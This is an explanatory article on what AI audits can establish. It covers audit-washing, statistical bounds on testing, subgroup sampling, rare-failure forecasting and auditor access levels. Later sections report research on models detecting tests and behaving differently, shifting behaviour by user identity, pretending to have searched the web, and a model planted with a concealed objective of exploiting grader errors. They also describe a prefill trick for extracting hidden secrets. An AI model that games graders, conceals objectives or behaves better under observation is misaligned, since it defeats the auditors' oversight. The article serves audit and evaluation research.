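# How much AI audits can cover, and how partial audits are misused

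## What is an AI audit, and what does its result claim?

An AI audit systematically checks an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria and reports the result. Employers commission audits of software that screens job applicants. State auditors examine the models that public agencies use to look for fraud, and European Union law requires the largest online platforms to have an outside audit every year. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models also let outside bodies examine those models, usually under private contracts. Most people who rely on the result, such as buyers, regulators, and job applicants whom the system has rejected, never see the work behind it.

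Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces the roots of AI auditing through several fields. The modern financial audit dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited statements to their investors. Safety audits grew out of the dangerous workplaces of the same century. In the social sciences, an "audit study" is a field experiment. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than similar ones with black-sounding names. Their experiment set out to expose a wrong, whereas a financial audit, according to Mökander, who draws on the sociologist Michael Power, exists mainly to produce comfort. The term "AI audit" now covers work of both kinds.

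### The parts of an audit

Much of the general vocabulary of auditing comes from ISO, the international standards body. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* page reproduces ISO's definition of an audit: a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. The current edition of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) proceeds from scope and criteria to evidence and findings, then to conclusions and a report. Applied to an AI system, this sequence has six parts.

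The object of an audit is a particular version of a particular system. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) does not count studies of hypothetical models as audits. The scope is the uses, risks and period the auditor examines. The criteria are the rules against which the auditor judges the evidence. They vary widely in precision, from a list of ethical principles to a numerical threshold such as the four-fifths rule in American hiring, under which a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) requires criteria that an auditor can verify and that are definite enough to permit an unambiguous opinion on each.

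Evidence may be test results, documents or interviews, depending on what access the company grants. The conclusion states how far that evidence meets the criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says the final report should give the scope, the reasoning, the level of confidence in the conclusion and the conditions under which the conclusion stays valid. Those conditions are easy to leave out, but someone who reads the report a year later will need them most.

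Some activities resemble audits but support different claims. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it, such as scoring a model on a benchmark. The score becomes audit evidence once an auditor compares it with a criterion and reports the conclusion. In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and try to make the system misbehave. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats this as one part of a wider programme of testing. A red team can prove that a flaw exists, but failing to find one does not show that the system complies with any rule.

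An impact assessment identifies the harms a system might do, ideally before anyone builds it. Canada's federal government requires one when a project's design begins and another before the system goes live. An assessment's output is open-ended, typically a ranked list of risks, whereas Lam and colleagues say an audit must end in a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, that others can act on. A certification is the formal statement a body issues once an audit has satisfied it. Someone who sees only the certificate learns the audit's conclusion but not the evidence for it, and often not the audit's scope.

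### Who audits, and what they check

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party, or internal, audit, the organisation checks itself or has an outsider do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer checks a supplier, as a hospital might check the vendor of its diagnostic software. In a third-party audit, the auditor is a body outside both the organisation and its customers, such as a certifier or a regulator.

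Writers on AI use the same terms for audits differently, which matters when a company advertises a result. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls contractors working for the developer second-party auditors and reserves third-party for organisations with no contract with the developer. Birhane and colleagues class every auditor with a contractual tie to the company as internal, including the "independent auditors" that EU platform law prescribes. If a developer pays a consultancy to test its hiring model, the audit is second-party under the first definition and internal under the second. The developer's marketing department could also defend calling it third-party, since the consultancy is neither the developer nor a customer. These labels don't establish whether payment compromises the auditor. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that internal auditors' independence is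 in doubt, but that they can see documents and data that outsiders may have to do without.

Audits also differ in what they examine. Mökander separates technology-oriented audits, which examine how a system's outputs respond to different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine whether the company manages quality properly. In a technology-oriented audit of a hiring tool, the auditor feeds in applications and compares the scores. In a process-oriented audit, the auditor asks whether the company tests each new release, who has the authority to stop one, and what happens to complaints. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) makes much the same distinction between auditing a system and auditing the internal controls of the organisation that provides it. The terminology is also unsettled, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026)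 reserves "audit" for the technical kind and calls the combination of the two "assurance".

Neither kind of audit can replace the other, because a company with sound procedures can still release a bad model, and a good test score on one version is weak evidence of how the company will handle the next. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole system and the organisation's risk from a partial unit of analysis, such as one component.

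An auditor may also report that a system "passed" without running any tests. Lam and colleagues call this indirect verification: the company does its own testing and submits the evidence, and the auditor judges its quality. They favour this approach, partly for efficiency and partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may be too close to their own tests to criticise them. But they concede that direct testing by the auditor may guard better against rubber-stamping.

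### What "it was audited" leaves open

A true statement about an audit can leave out a lot, as this invented case shows. A benefits agency buys a model that flags claims for possible fraud, and hires an auditor to test its error rates. To pass, the model must wrongly flag no more than 5% of honest claims and catch at least 80% of fraudulent ones. In March the auditor runs release 3 on 10,000 closed cases, of which 200 were fraudulent. The model catches 170 of the 200, or 85%, and wrongly flags 392 of the 9,800 honest claims, or 4%. It passes, and the auditor has done nothing wrong. The agency now truthfully states on its website, "Our fraud model was independently audited."

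The first gap is behaviour that the auditor did not test. If the closed cases include hardly any self-employed people with irregular incomes, the 4% is not reliable for them. The same problem arises in forensic DNA analysis. American crime laboratories use software to estimate how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Before using it, they must run a validation study, partly to establish the range of samples on which the software performs acceptably. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) describes two federal cases in which courts threw out results because the samples lay outside the laboratory's tested range. The paper also examines five published validation reports. All five could count as compliant with the national standard, but none of the laboratories had used observed failures to set the limits of that range.

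More testing of the same kind will not reveal risks that nobody considered. The agency's criterion covers only errors overall. Suppose 800 of the honest claims came from people with a second nationality, and the model wrongly flagged 96 of them. That is 12%, against 3.3% for everyone else, but the total is still 392. The auditor had the data to find this disparity, but no criterion required checking for it. Privacy, security and the claimant's chance to contest a decision would also need separate criteria. Companies can exploit the choice of criteria. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which presents a method for measuring bias in language models, warns that a firm might audit only the metrics on which it does well.

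The audit also did not examine how the model's output is used. Of the 562 claims the model flagged, 392 were honest, about seven in ten. That may be tolerable if a caseworker reads each file before doing anything. If the agency freezes payments as soon as a flag appears, the same model will cut off hundreds of people who did nothing wrong. A test of error rates would give both agencies the same result. Even so, the field focuses heavily on the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

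Finally, the system can change after the audit. In June the vendor retrains the model on new cases and ships release 4, but leaves the sentence on the website. Ema and colleagues treat regular retraining after release as characteristic of AI services. Developers of the most capable general-purpose systems keep adjusting the models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about such a system may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

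An auditor who knows about these gaps can describe them in the report, but it is harder to account for what the company never disclosed. The auditor would have to confirm that every relevant system, training run and decision process has come to light. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and regard it as the central difficulty for audits that aim at high confidence.

### Audit-washing

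In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu examined how such results are misused. Audit-washing, a term modelled on greenwashing, means using an inadequate or narrow audit to claim an assurance that it does not give. They argue that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harm it was supposed to reduce. One of their examples is privacy assessments. American regulators often settle cases on condition that the company obtains an outside assessment of its privacy programme, and the assessor measures the programme against the company's own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which, as the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle found, courts had ruled against it several times over its services.

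Goodman and Trehu's remedy begins with four questions: who conducts the audit, what it examines, why, and how, meaning by what method and to what standard. They apply these questions to the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018 from a team led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The final report, in 2020, criticized the company harshly. But the audit covered only the United States, followed no standard fixed in advance, and included no way to make Facebook act on its findings. Goodman and Trehu conclude that there was still a risk of audit-washing. That seems right, and it shows that a tough auditor resolves only the question of who conducts the audit.

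The Netherlands Court of Audit did better on most of the questions when it examined nine government algorithms in 2022. It had published its framework beforehand, and it asked what officials did with each algorithm's output, a question missing from the invented case above. Six of the nine algorithms failed. Goodman and Trehu still found the method too loosely specified for comparison with audits elsewhere. They argue from cases and a survey of legislation, so they explain how audit-washing works but not how common it is.

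People can also be misled without anyone trying to mislead them. Financial auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and what the auditor agreed to check. People can easily misunderstand AI audits in the same way, and it becomes audit-washing when someone takes advantage of that misunderstanding.

Partial audits are still useful. No auditor can test every input or foresee every use, and Mökander concludes from the history of food safety that audits reduce the risk of incidents but never eliminate it. Lam and colleagues favor a narrow scope because it makes audits comparable and lets others measure how well the auditor performed. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may cover only one domain, provided that the field as a whole covers the rest. A narrow audit can also reveal an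 important failure. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested systems that classify faces by gender and found them markedly more accurate on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women. They needed to test only this one task, because the failure they found is real regardless of what else they examined.

A clean result holds only for what the audit covered, so its wording matters. The benefits agency could have written that in March, release 3 wrongly flagged 4% of the honest claims in a sample of closed cases, and that nobody had compared results across nationalities or checked what happened to people after they were flagged.

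## How much of a system's behaviour can testing cover?

Even within an audit's scope, no finite set of tests can rule out a failure that didn't occur during testing. Auditors can use elementary statistics to work out how common such a failure might still be.

Suppose an auditor runs n tests and sees no failure. Let p be the true failure rate, meaning the share of all uses on which the system fails. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p, so n independent uses all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, the auditor rules out any p that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

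(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators expect drug companies to use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial.

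A system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. Lowering this upper bound to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | about 570,000 |
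| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 100 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the tests cannot tell.

The 520 in the table is the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model which responds harmfully to one in 1,000 requests would still pass all 520 59% of the time. Kaur still defends such benchmarks, because 299 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, and seven of the eight test suites in Kaur's review are larger than that. But ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites has 2,100. A clean result from today's public test sets is therefore good evidence about common failures, such as insulting replies, but very weak evidence about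 rare catastrophic ones, such as usable help with a weapon.

### When the bound does not hold

The 3/n bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 queries from real users. By a standard measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This may not be a flaw in a test of deliberate misuse, since the real queries came from ordinary users, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with. But wording can matter a lot. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked models whether they were human or AI and recorded whether they disclosed that they were AI. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the responses, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%.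 If the test prompts leave out the phrasings that cause failures, passing every test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use, however many prompts the auditor tries.

The tests must also be independent. Test writers often produce prompts in families, by filling in a template or paraphrasing, and a model that handles one member of a family well will probably handle the others well too. A standard correction, which Kaur calls rough, divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 prompts carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 10 in 10,000. Reports don't always include the figures needed for this correction. Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2 stated that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response more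 harmful than a fixed refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that readers can't work out from the report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

A third assumption is that the scoring catches every failure. In large test runs, the scorer is usually another language model. If it misses 40% of failures, the bound for 10,000 clean tests rises from 3 to 5 in 10,000, and if it cannot recognise some kind of failure at all, there is no bound for that kind. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects before accepting that a trial found none. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union), recommends checking automated scores against human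 judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation tempts evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

Finally, the bound applies to one unchanged system. If the developer fixes a failure, the fixed version is a new system and, strictly, the count starts again from zero. Behaviour can also drift between releases. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. For the typical kind, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may account for some of the drift, but users would still have experienced it.

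### Subgroups use up the data

As in the invented benefits case, an overall failure rate can hide a much higher one in a particular group. Checking every group takes far more data than checking the total. Two sexes, seven ethnic groups, five age bands and two disability categories make 2 × 7 × 5 × 2 = 140 combinations, so a sample of ten thousand cases has an average of about 71 per combination. If the sample contains no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.03% overall, but about 4% for a group of 71. To get the 0.03% bound for every group, the auditor would need 1.4 million cases, spread evenly across the groups.

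People are not evenly spread across demographic groups. Suppose one ethnic group makes up 2% of the population, one age band 15%, and disabled people 10%. If these traits are unrelated, a sample of 10,000 people will contain, on average, one or two disabled women of that age and ethnicity.

Differences between groups are also hard to measure. If a hiring tool selects 50% of one group of 71 job applicants and 38% of another, it fails the four-fifths rule. But with groups this small, the gap of 12 percentage points has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the auditor can't tell whether the tool treats the groups differently or the gap arose by chance. Merging small groups gives larger samples, but the average can then hide a harm that falls only on, say, older disabled women. With 140 groups to check at the usual 5% level, about seven will look abnormal by chance alone. The auditor also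 has to choose among measures of fairness that can conflict.

### Searching for failures

Auditors can search for rare failures that random testing misses. Red-teamers do this by hand, changing their approach after each attempt, and automated tools adjust prompts to make the system fail. These searches find far more failures per attempt than random tests do. But the attempts don't represent ordinary use, so the share of attempts that produce a failure doesn't show how often users will encounter the problem.

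*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play people of different races, genders and political views, with 20 invented characters per group, and choose between two actions in everyday situations. The audit paired 268 activities with each of the three traits, making 804 pairings, and the model wrote a scenario for each. When a scenario showed no clear difference between groups, the model could write a new one, up to three times. The audit found 506 cases of apparent bias, in every area of daily life it examined. The paper describes these as discovered cases rather than an estimate of frequency, so they don't show that the model is biased in 63% of everyday decisions. They do establish that such bias reaches well beyond hiring and lending, where most auditors look.

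A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. The strength of that trial as evidence depends on how often the same kind of search would give a positive result on a model that has the flaw, and on one that does not. If those rates are 90% and 10%, a single failed search cuts the odds that the flaw is present to a ninth of what they were. If they are 90% and 85%, it cuts the odds by only a third. Auditors can estimate the first rate by trying the search on a reference model known to have the flaw. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the success rate.

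For the same reason, a failed attempt to get a model to do something does not prove that it can't. The result depends on the prompts, the tools the testers gave the model and how long they let it work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators can seriously underestimate a model's abilities if their elicitation, the effort to draw those abilities out, is weak. How much failed attempts show therefore depends on how hard the testers tried, which an outsider cannot judge unless the audit report describes the effort. A model may also perform below its ability when it detects a test. Kaur notes that success against a reference model then makes the search look more informative than it is.

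*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adds that searches can turn up failures too rare to matter and miss others because the searcher attacked in the wrong place.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a test set. An ordinary test sends a prompt once and records pass or fail. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each prompt will produce the bad behaviour, either by sampling many responses or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to a particular output. A prompt that looks harmless in one try might produce the behaviour once in 10,000 tries. Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and they found that these top probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of prompts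 grows.

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the riskiest 1% succeed at least once in 10,000 tries, and the riskiest 0.1% at least once in 1,000. These probabilities are 10^−4 and 10^−3, so making the group ten times more select shrinks the exponent by a quarter. In the pattern that Jones and colleagues found, each further tenfold step shrinks it by the same proportion, first to −2.25 and then to about −1.7. The second of these steps corresponds to the riskiest prompt in 100,000, which is forecast to succeed about 2% of the time, far more often than any prompt in the test set. The actual method fits this trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set.

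They tested it on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the single riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a pass/fail test that found no failures on the same prompts would have given no forecast.

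The forecast holds only if the prompts in real use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and if attackers don't adapt to the model. It is also sensitive to which ten prompts happen to be the riskiest. The researchers checked it only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. From 10,000 tests, that reaches 10 million uses, a tenth of one day's traffic in the example above. They expect the pattern to continue further, but checking would have meant generating millions or billions of queries. Later work has refined the approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which harm estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries reliably predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. Like the earlier experiment, it did not test the forecast on queries from a different source.

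### Models that respond to the test itself

So far we have assumed that a model responds to a prompt in a test as it would in real use. Recent models can often tell tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the tests no longer sample its ordinary behaviour, and the 3/n bound fails however large n is.

Models' ability to tell tests from real use is well established. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from every group of traditional tests as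 tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Often the format revealed the test, for example because the question read like an exam.

Li and colleagues say that they measured an ability, and that a model may have it without acting on it. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly, an assumption nobody has checked.

Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests noticeably more or less often depending on whether they appeared to be under observation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises other experiments, in which researchers edited the written reasoning of open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download. Adding or deleting remarks about being tested barely changed the answers.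 But according to Li and colleagues, several teams did change a model's safety-relevant behaviour by altering the related activity inside it. These results are compatible if the written reasoning often leaves out whatever drives the response. Outside auditors usually cannot alter the internal activity of commercial models to check. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

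A model's behaviour can also depend on who the user is. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce published *user awareness in frontier models*, a study of this effect by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. The study used 280 real or invented user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The model received the user's name, email address and occupation as background, much as a coding assistant does when someone logs in. It then did four tasks in which the user's identity should make no difference: predicting its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimating its chance of solving hard problems, grading other responses, and handling borderline harmful requests. Each task used the same set of about 100 items for every identity.

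Anthropic's Claude models were slightly more cautious with the well-known AI people than with ordinary users. Their confidence that they would act as they had just said fell by 1.4 percentage points, and their confidence in solving hard problems fell by 1.5 points. Grades fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. The models also reasoned before answering the dilemmas more often, by 4 percentage points. The shifts were in the same direction but smaller for invented employees of the same organisations.

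These averages are too small to undermine most audits, but a few people account for much of the effect. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. For the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to treat them as suspicious. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest effects. A comparison of 24 models from six families, which focused on Askell, found lower confidence in 22 of them, with a statistically significant drop in 16. The researchers stress that the shifts imply nothing about the people named.

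Some features of the design probably make the effect look larger than it generally is. Zhong and colleagues ran a pilot, scaled up the tasks that had shown a signal, and dropped others, including one in which the model judged whether transcripts contained cheating. They also picked Claude models that had shown some of the largest effects, and they mostly measured models' self-reports or grading rather than their performance on important work. However, when they repeated most of the study with a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, the shifts in confidence and grading reappeared, although different people caused the largest ones and Askell ranked only 45th. Focusing on one person may therefore understate the effect in other models.

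Auditors often test with made-up names and companies, which would miss any behaviour that depends on a real, recognisable user. An auditor who logs in with a work address at a well-known safety organisation might instead trigger behaviour that most users wouldn't see. Reading the model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch these effects. The user's identity appeared in 64% of reasoning traces from GLM-4.6 and 30% from Claude Opus 4.5, both older models. In the latest GPT and Claude models the figure is below 3%, yet their behaviour still shifts with the user's identity. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception at 63%.

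### Can real use fill the gap?

One response to all these limits is to combine testing with monitoring of real use, where the high volume helps auditors find rare failures. In the example with 100 million uses a day, 10,000 tests could miss a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, but checking just 1% of one day's traffic would reveal about 300 failures. Real use also gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking."

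Monitoring finds failures only after they have reached users, so Williams and colleagues tried to get some of its benefits before release. They took real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted the bad replies. GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The method correctly predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common from one model to the next in 92% of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

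The method is worse at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment, which engineers may be able to fix. Outsiders don't have OpenAI's private logs, but with a public collection of older conversations, the method still picked the better behaved of two models 64% of the time.

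This method cannot reliably find rare failures either. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They could rule out only kinds that occur in more than 0.00286% of replies, or about 2,900 times a day at 100 million uses a day. That threshold is well above 3/n because they assumed the search would need ten examples to reliably notice a pattern, and allowed for up to ten unknown patterns at once. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in the sample.

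Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, has a more basic objection to sampling real use. "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen," he told Krywko. The simulations partly address this objection, since a retrospective test found that they would have exposed the calculator habit before the first model with it went on sale. But that habit was fairly common, and ordinary conversations were enough to bring it out. Williams and colleagues concede that old conversations may not reveal risks that come with new abilities. For example, a company that lets its model spend customers' money for the first time has no earlier conversations in which a model could do so.

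## What does an auditor need to see?

Most of the tests described so far need only a way to send inputs to a system and read its outputs. An auditor who can also look inside the model, or read the company's records and question its staff, can answer questions that prompting alone cannot. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call access to inputs and outputs "black-box" and access to the model's internals "white-box", both terms from software testing. They added "outside-the-box" for access to what surrounds the model, such as company records and staff.

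### Three kinds of access

With black-box access, an auditor can choose inputs and read outputs, which is enough to measure how a system treats any input the auditor thinks of. For example, an auditor of a hiring tool can submit the same application under different names and compare the scores. But the auditor can't tell from the scores why the tool treats the names differently, or which part of the system is responsible. If a chatbot refuses to help make a weapon, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that screens requests. The difference matters because someone who stole the model could run it without the filter. A black-box auditor can't test the two separately unless the company switches the filter off.

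White-box access covers the whole trained model. The auditor can inspect its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Gradients show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the result. To check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it, the auditor can train the model further on a few harmful examples and see whether the ability returns. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of examples undid the safety training almost entirely. But white-box access doesn't reveal whether the developer knew about the ability, or what customers do with the model. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and lets the auditor see some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word.

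Outside-the-box access lets an auditor investigate where a fault came from, whether the company knew about it and how it responded. For example, the auditor can search the training data for material that should not be there. Researchers who searched widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. An auditor who can see the results of the company's internal tests can also concentrate on what the company did not test.

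An auditor cannot determine from these records how the finished system behaves. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same training data can produce many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. The same is true of a training procedure or an architecture. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked the company to justify it, but would have had to measure the running system to find out how much misinformation the formula spread.

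### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that an audit aiming at a high level of scrutiny needs more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. Their first reason is that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor must guess where the failures are. Gradients replace much of the guesswork because they show which change to an input would push the model closer to a failure. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running a gradient search on a different model with public weights, then reusing the results on the closed models. Such searches often produce gibberish that no human tester would think of typing.

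Black-box results are also easier for a developer to manipulate. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Their other main argument is that white-box access helps auditors show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor is checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples and look for pandering, while white-box access lets the auditor train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do so, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics and so can't adapt to them. This is stronger evidence than a large set of unobjectionable replies, though a classifier may also fail because the auditor built it badly. Casper and colleagues accept that methods for interpreting a model's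 internals are imperfect. They also want every audit report to state what access the auditor had, since readers can't otherwise judge the result.

Cen and Alur, by contrast, defend black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit. Black-box tests examine the system that people will use, whereas data and documents describe only how the company made it. The tests also cost less, protect trade secrets, and still work after the developer changes the model's design. Cen and Alur acknowledge that such tests cannot reveal whether the developer followed good practice or what it intended, which often matters in law. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and the right level of access depends largely on the audit's criterion. An auditor with representative applications may need only black-box access to measure a hiring tool's selection rate for each group, but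 black-box tests alone are weak evidence that a model cannot help anyone make a weapon.

The burden of proof affects how much a company will choose to disclose. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test. The auditor can presume that a system is within its permitted limit and look for strong evidence that it isn't, or presume that it exceeds the limit and leave the company to disprove it.

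In the invented benefits case, the model is allowed to wrongly flag at most 5% of honest claims. Suppose its true rate is 8% and the vendor decides how many records to hand over. If the vendor supplies 100 honest claims, 8 of them wrongly flagged, the auditor cannot reject the presumption of compliance at the usual 5% significance level, because a model exactly at the limit would do at least this badly about 13% of the time. With 1,000 records and 80 wrong flags, the auditor could reject it. The vendor therefore benefits from supplying few records. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the incentive reverses. A vendor whose model has a true rate of 3% would want to supply 1,000 records, because 30 wrong flags in 1,000 would be enough to reject that presumption, while 3 in 100 would not.

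### Looking for planted faults

To learn which access helps in practice, researchers run auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In the best-known one, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the automated graders that developers use to reward good answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later built on the method.

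That result fits the case for deeper access, but there was only one losing team, and it lacked both the weights and the data. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a follow-up, also in 2025, in which an AI agent played the same game many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and 42% of the time when many agents pooled their findings. In one run, it started by noticing that the model recommended bottled water too often. White-box evidence from tools for reading the model's internals and outside-the-box evidence from a search of the training data were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, which may have inflated its score.

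Newer tools may reduce an auditor's need for training data. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models trained together, one that describes the activations in words and another that tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers used one while Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.8. They found cases in which the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading, so a black-box auditor could not have noticed it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses an experiment in which an auditing agent with this tool found the root cause of a behaviour without seeing the training data, which agents with earlier tools had not managed. It also warns that the describing model can infer things that the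 activations don't contain. An auditor therefore has to check a description by other means, such as altering the activations to see whether the behaviour changes.

Other games give less support to white-box methods. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. White-box tools helped an AI auditor guess the secret, but black-box methods worked best. In one, the auditor wrote the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue.

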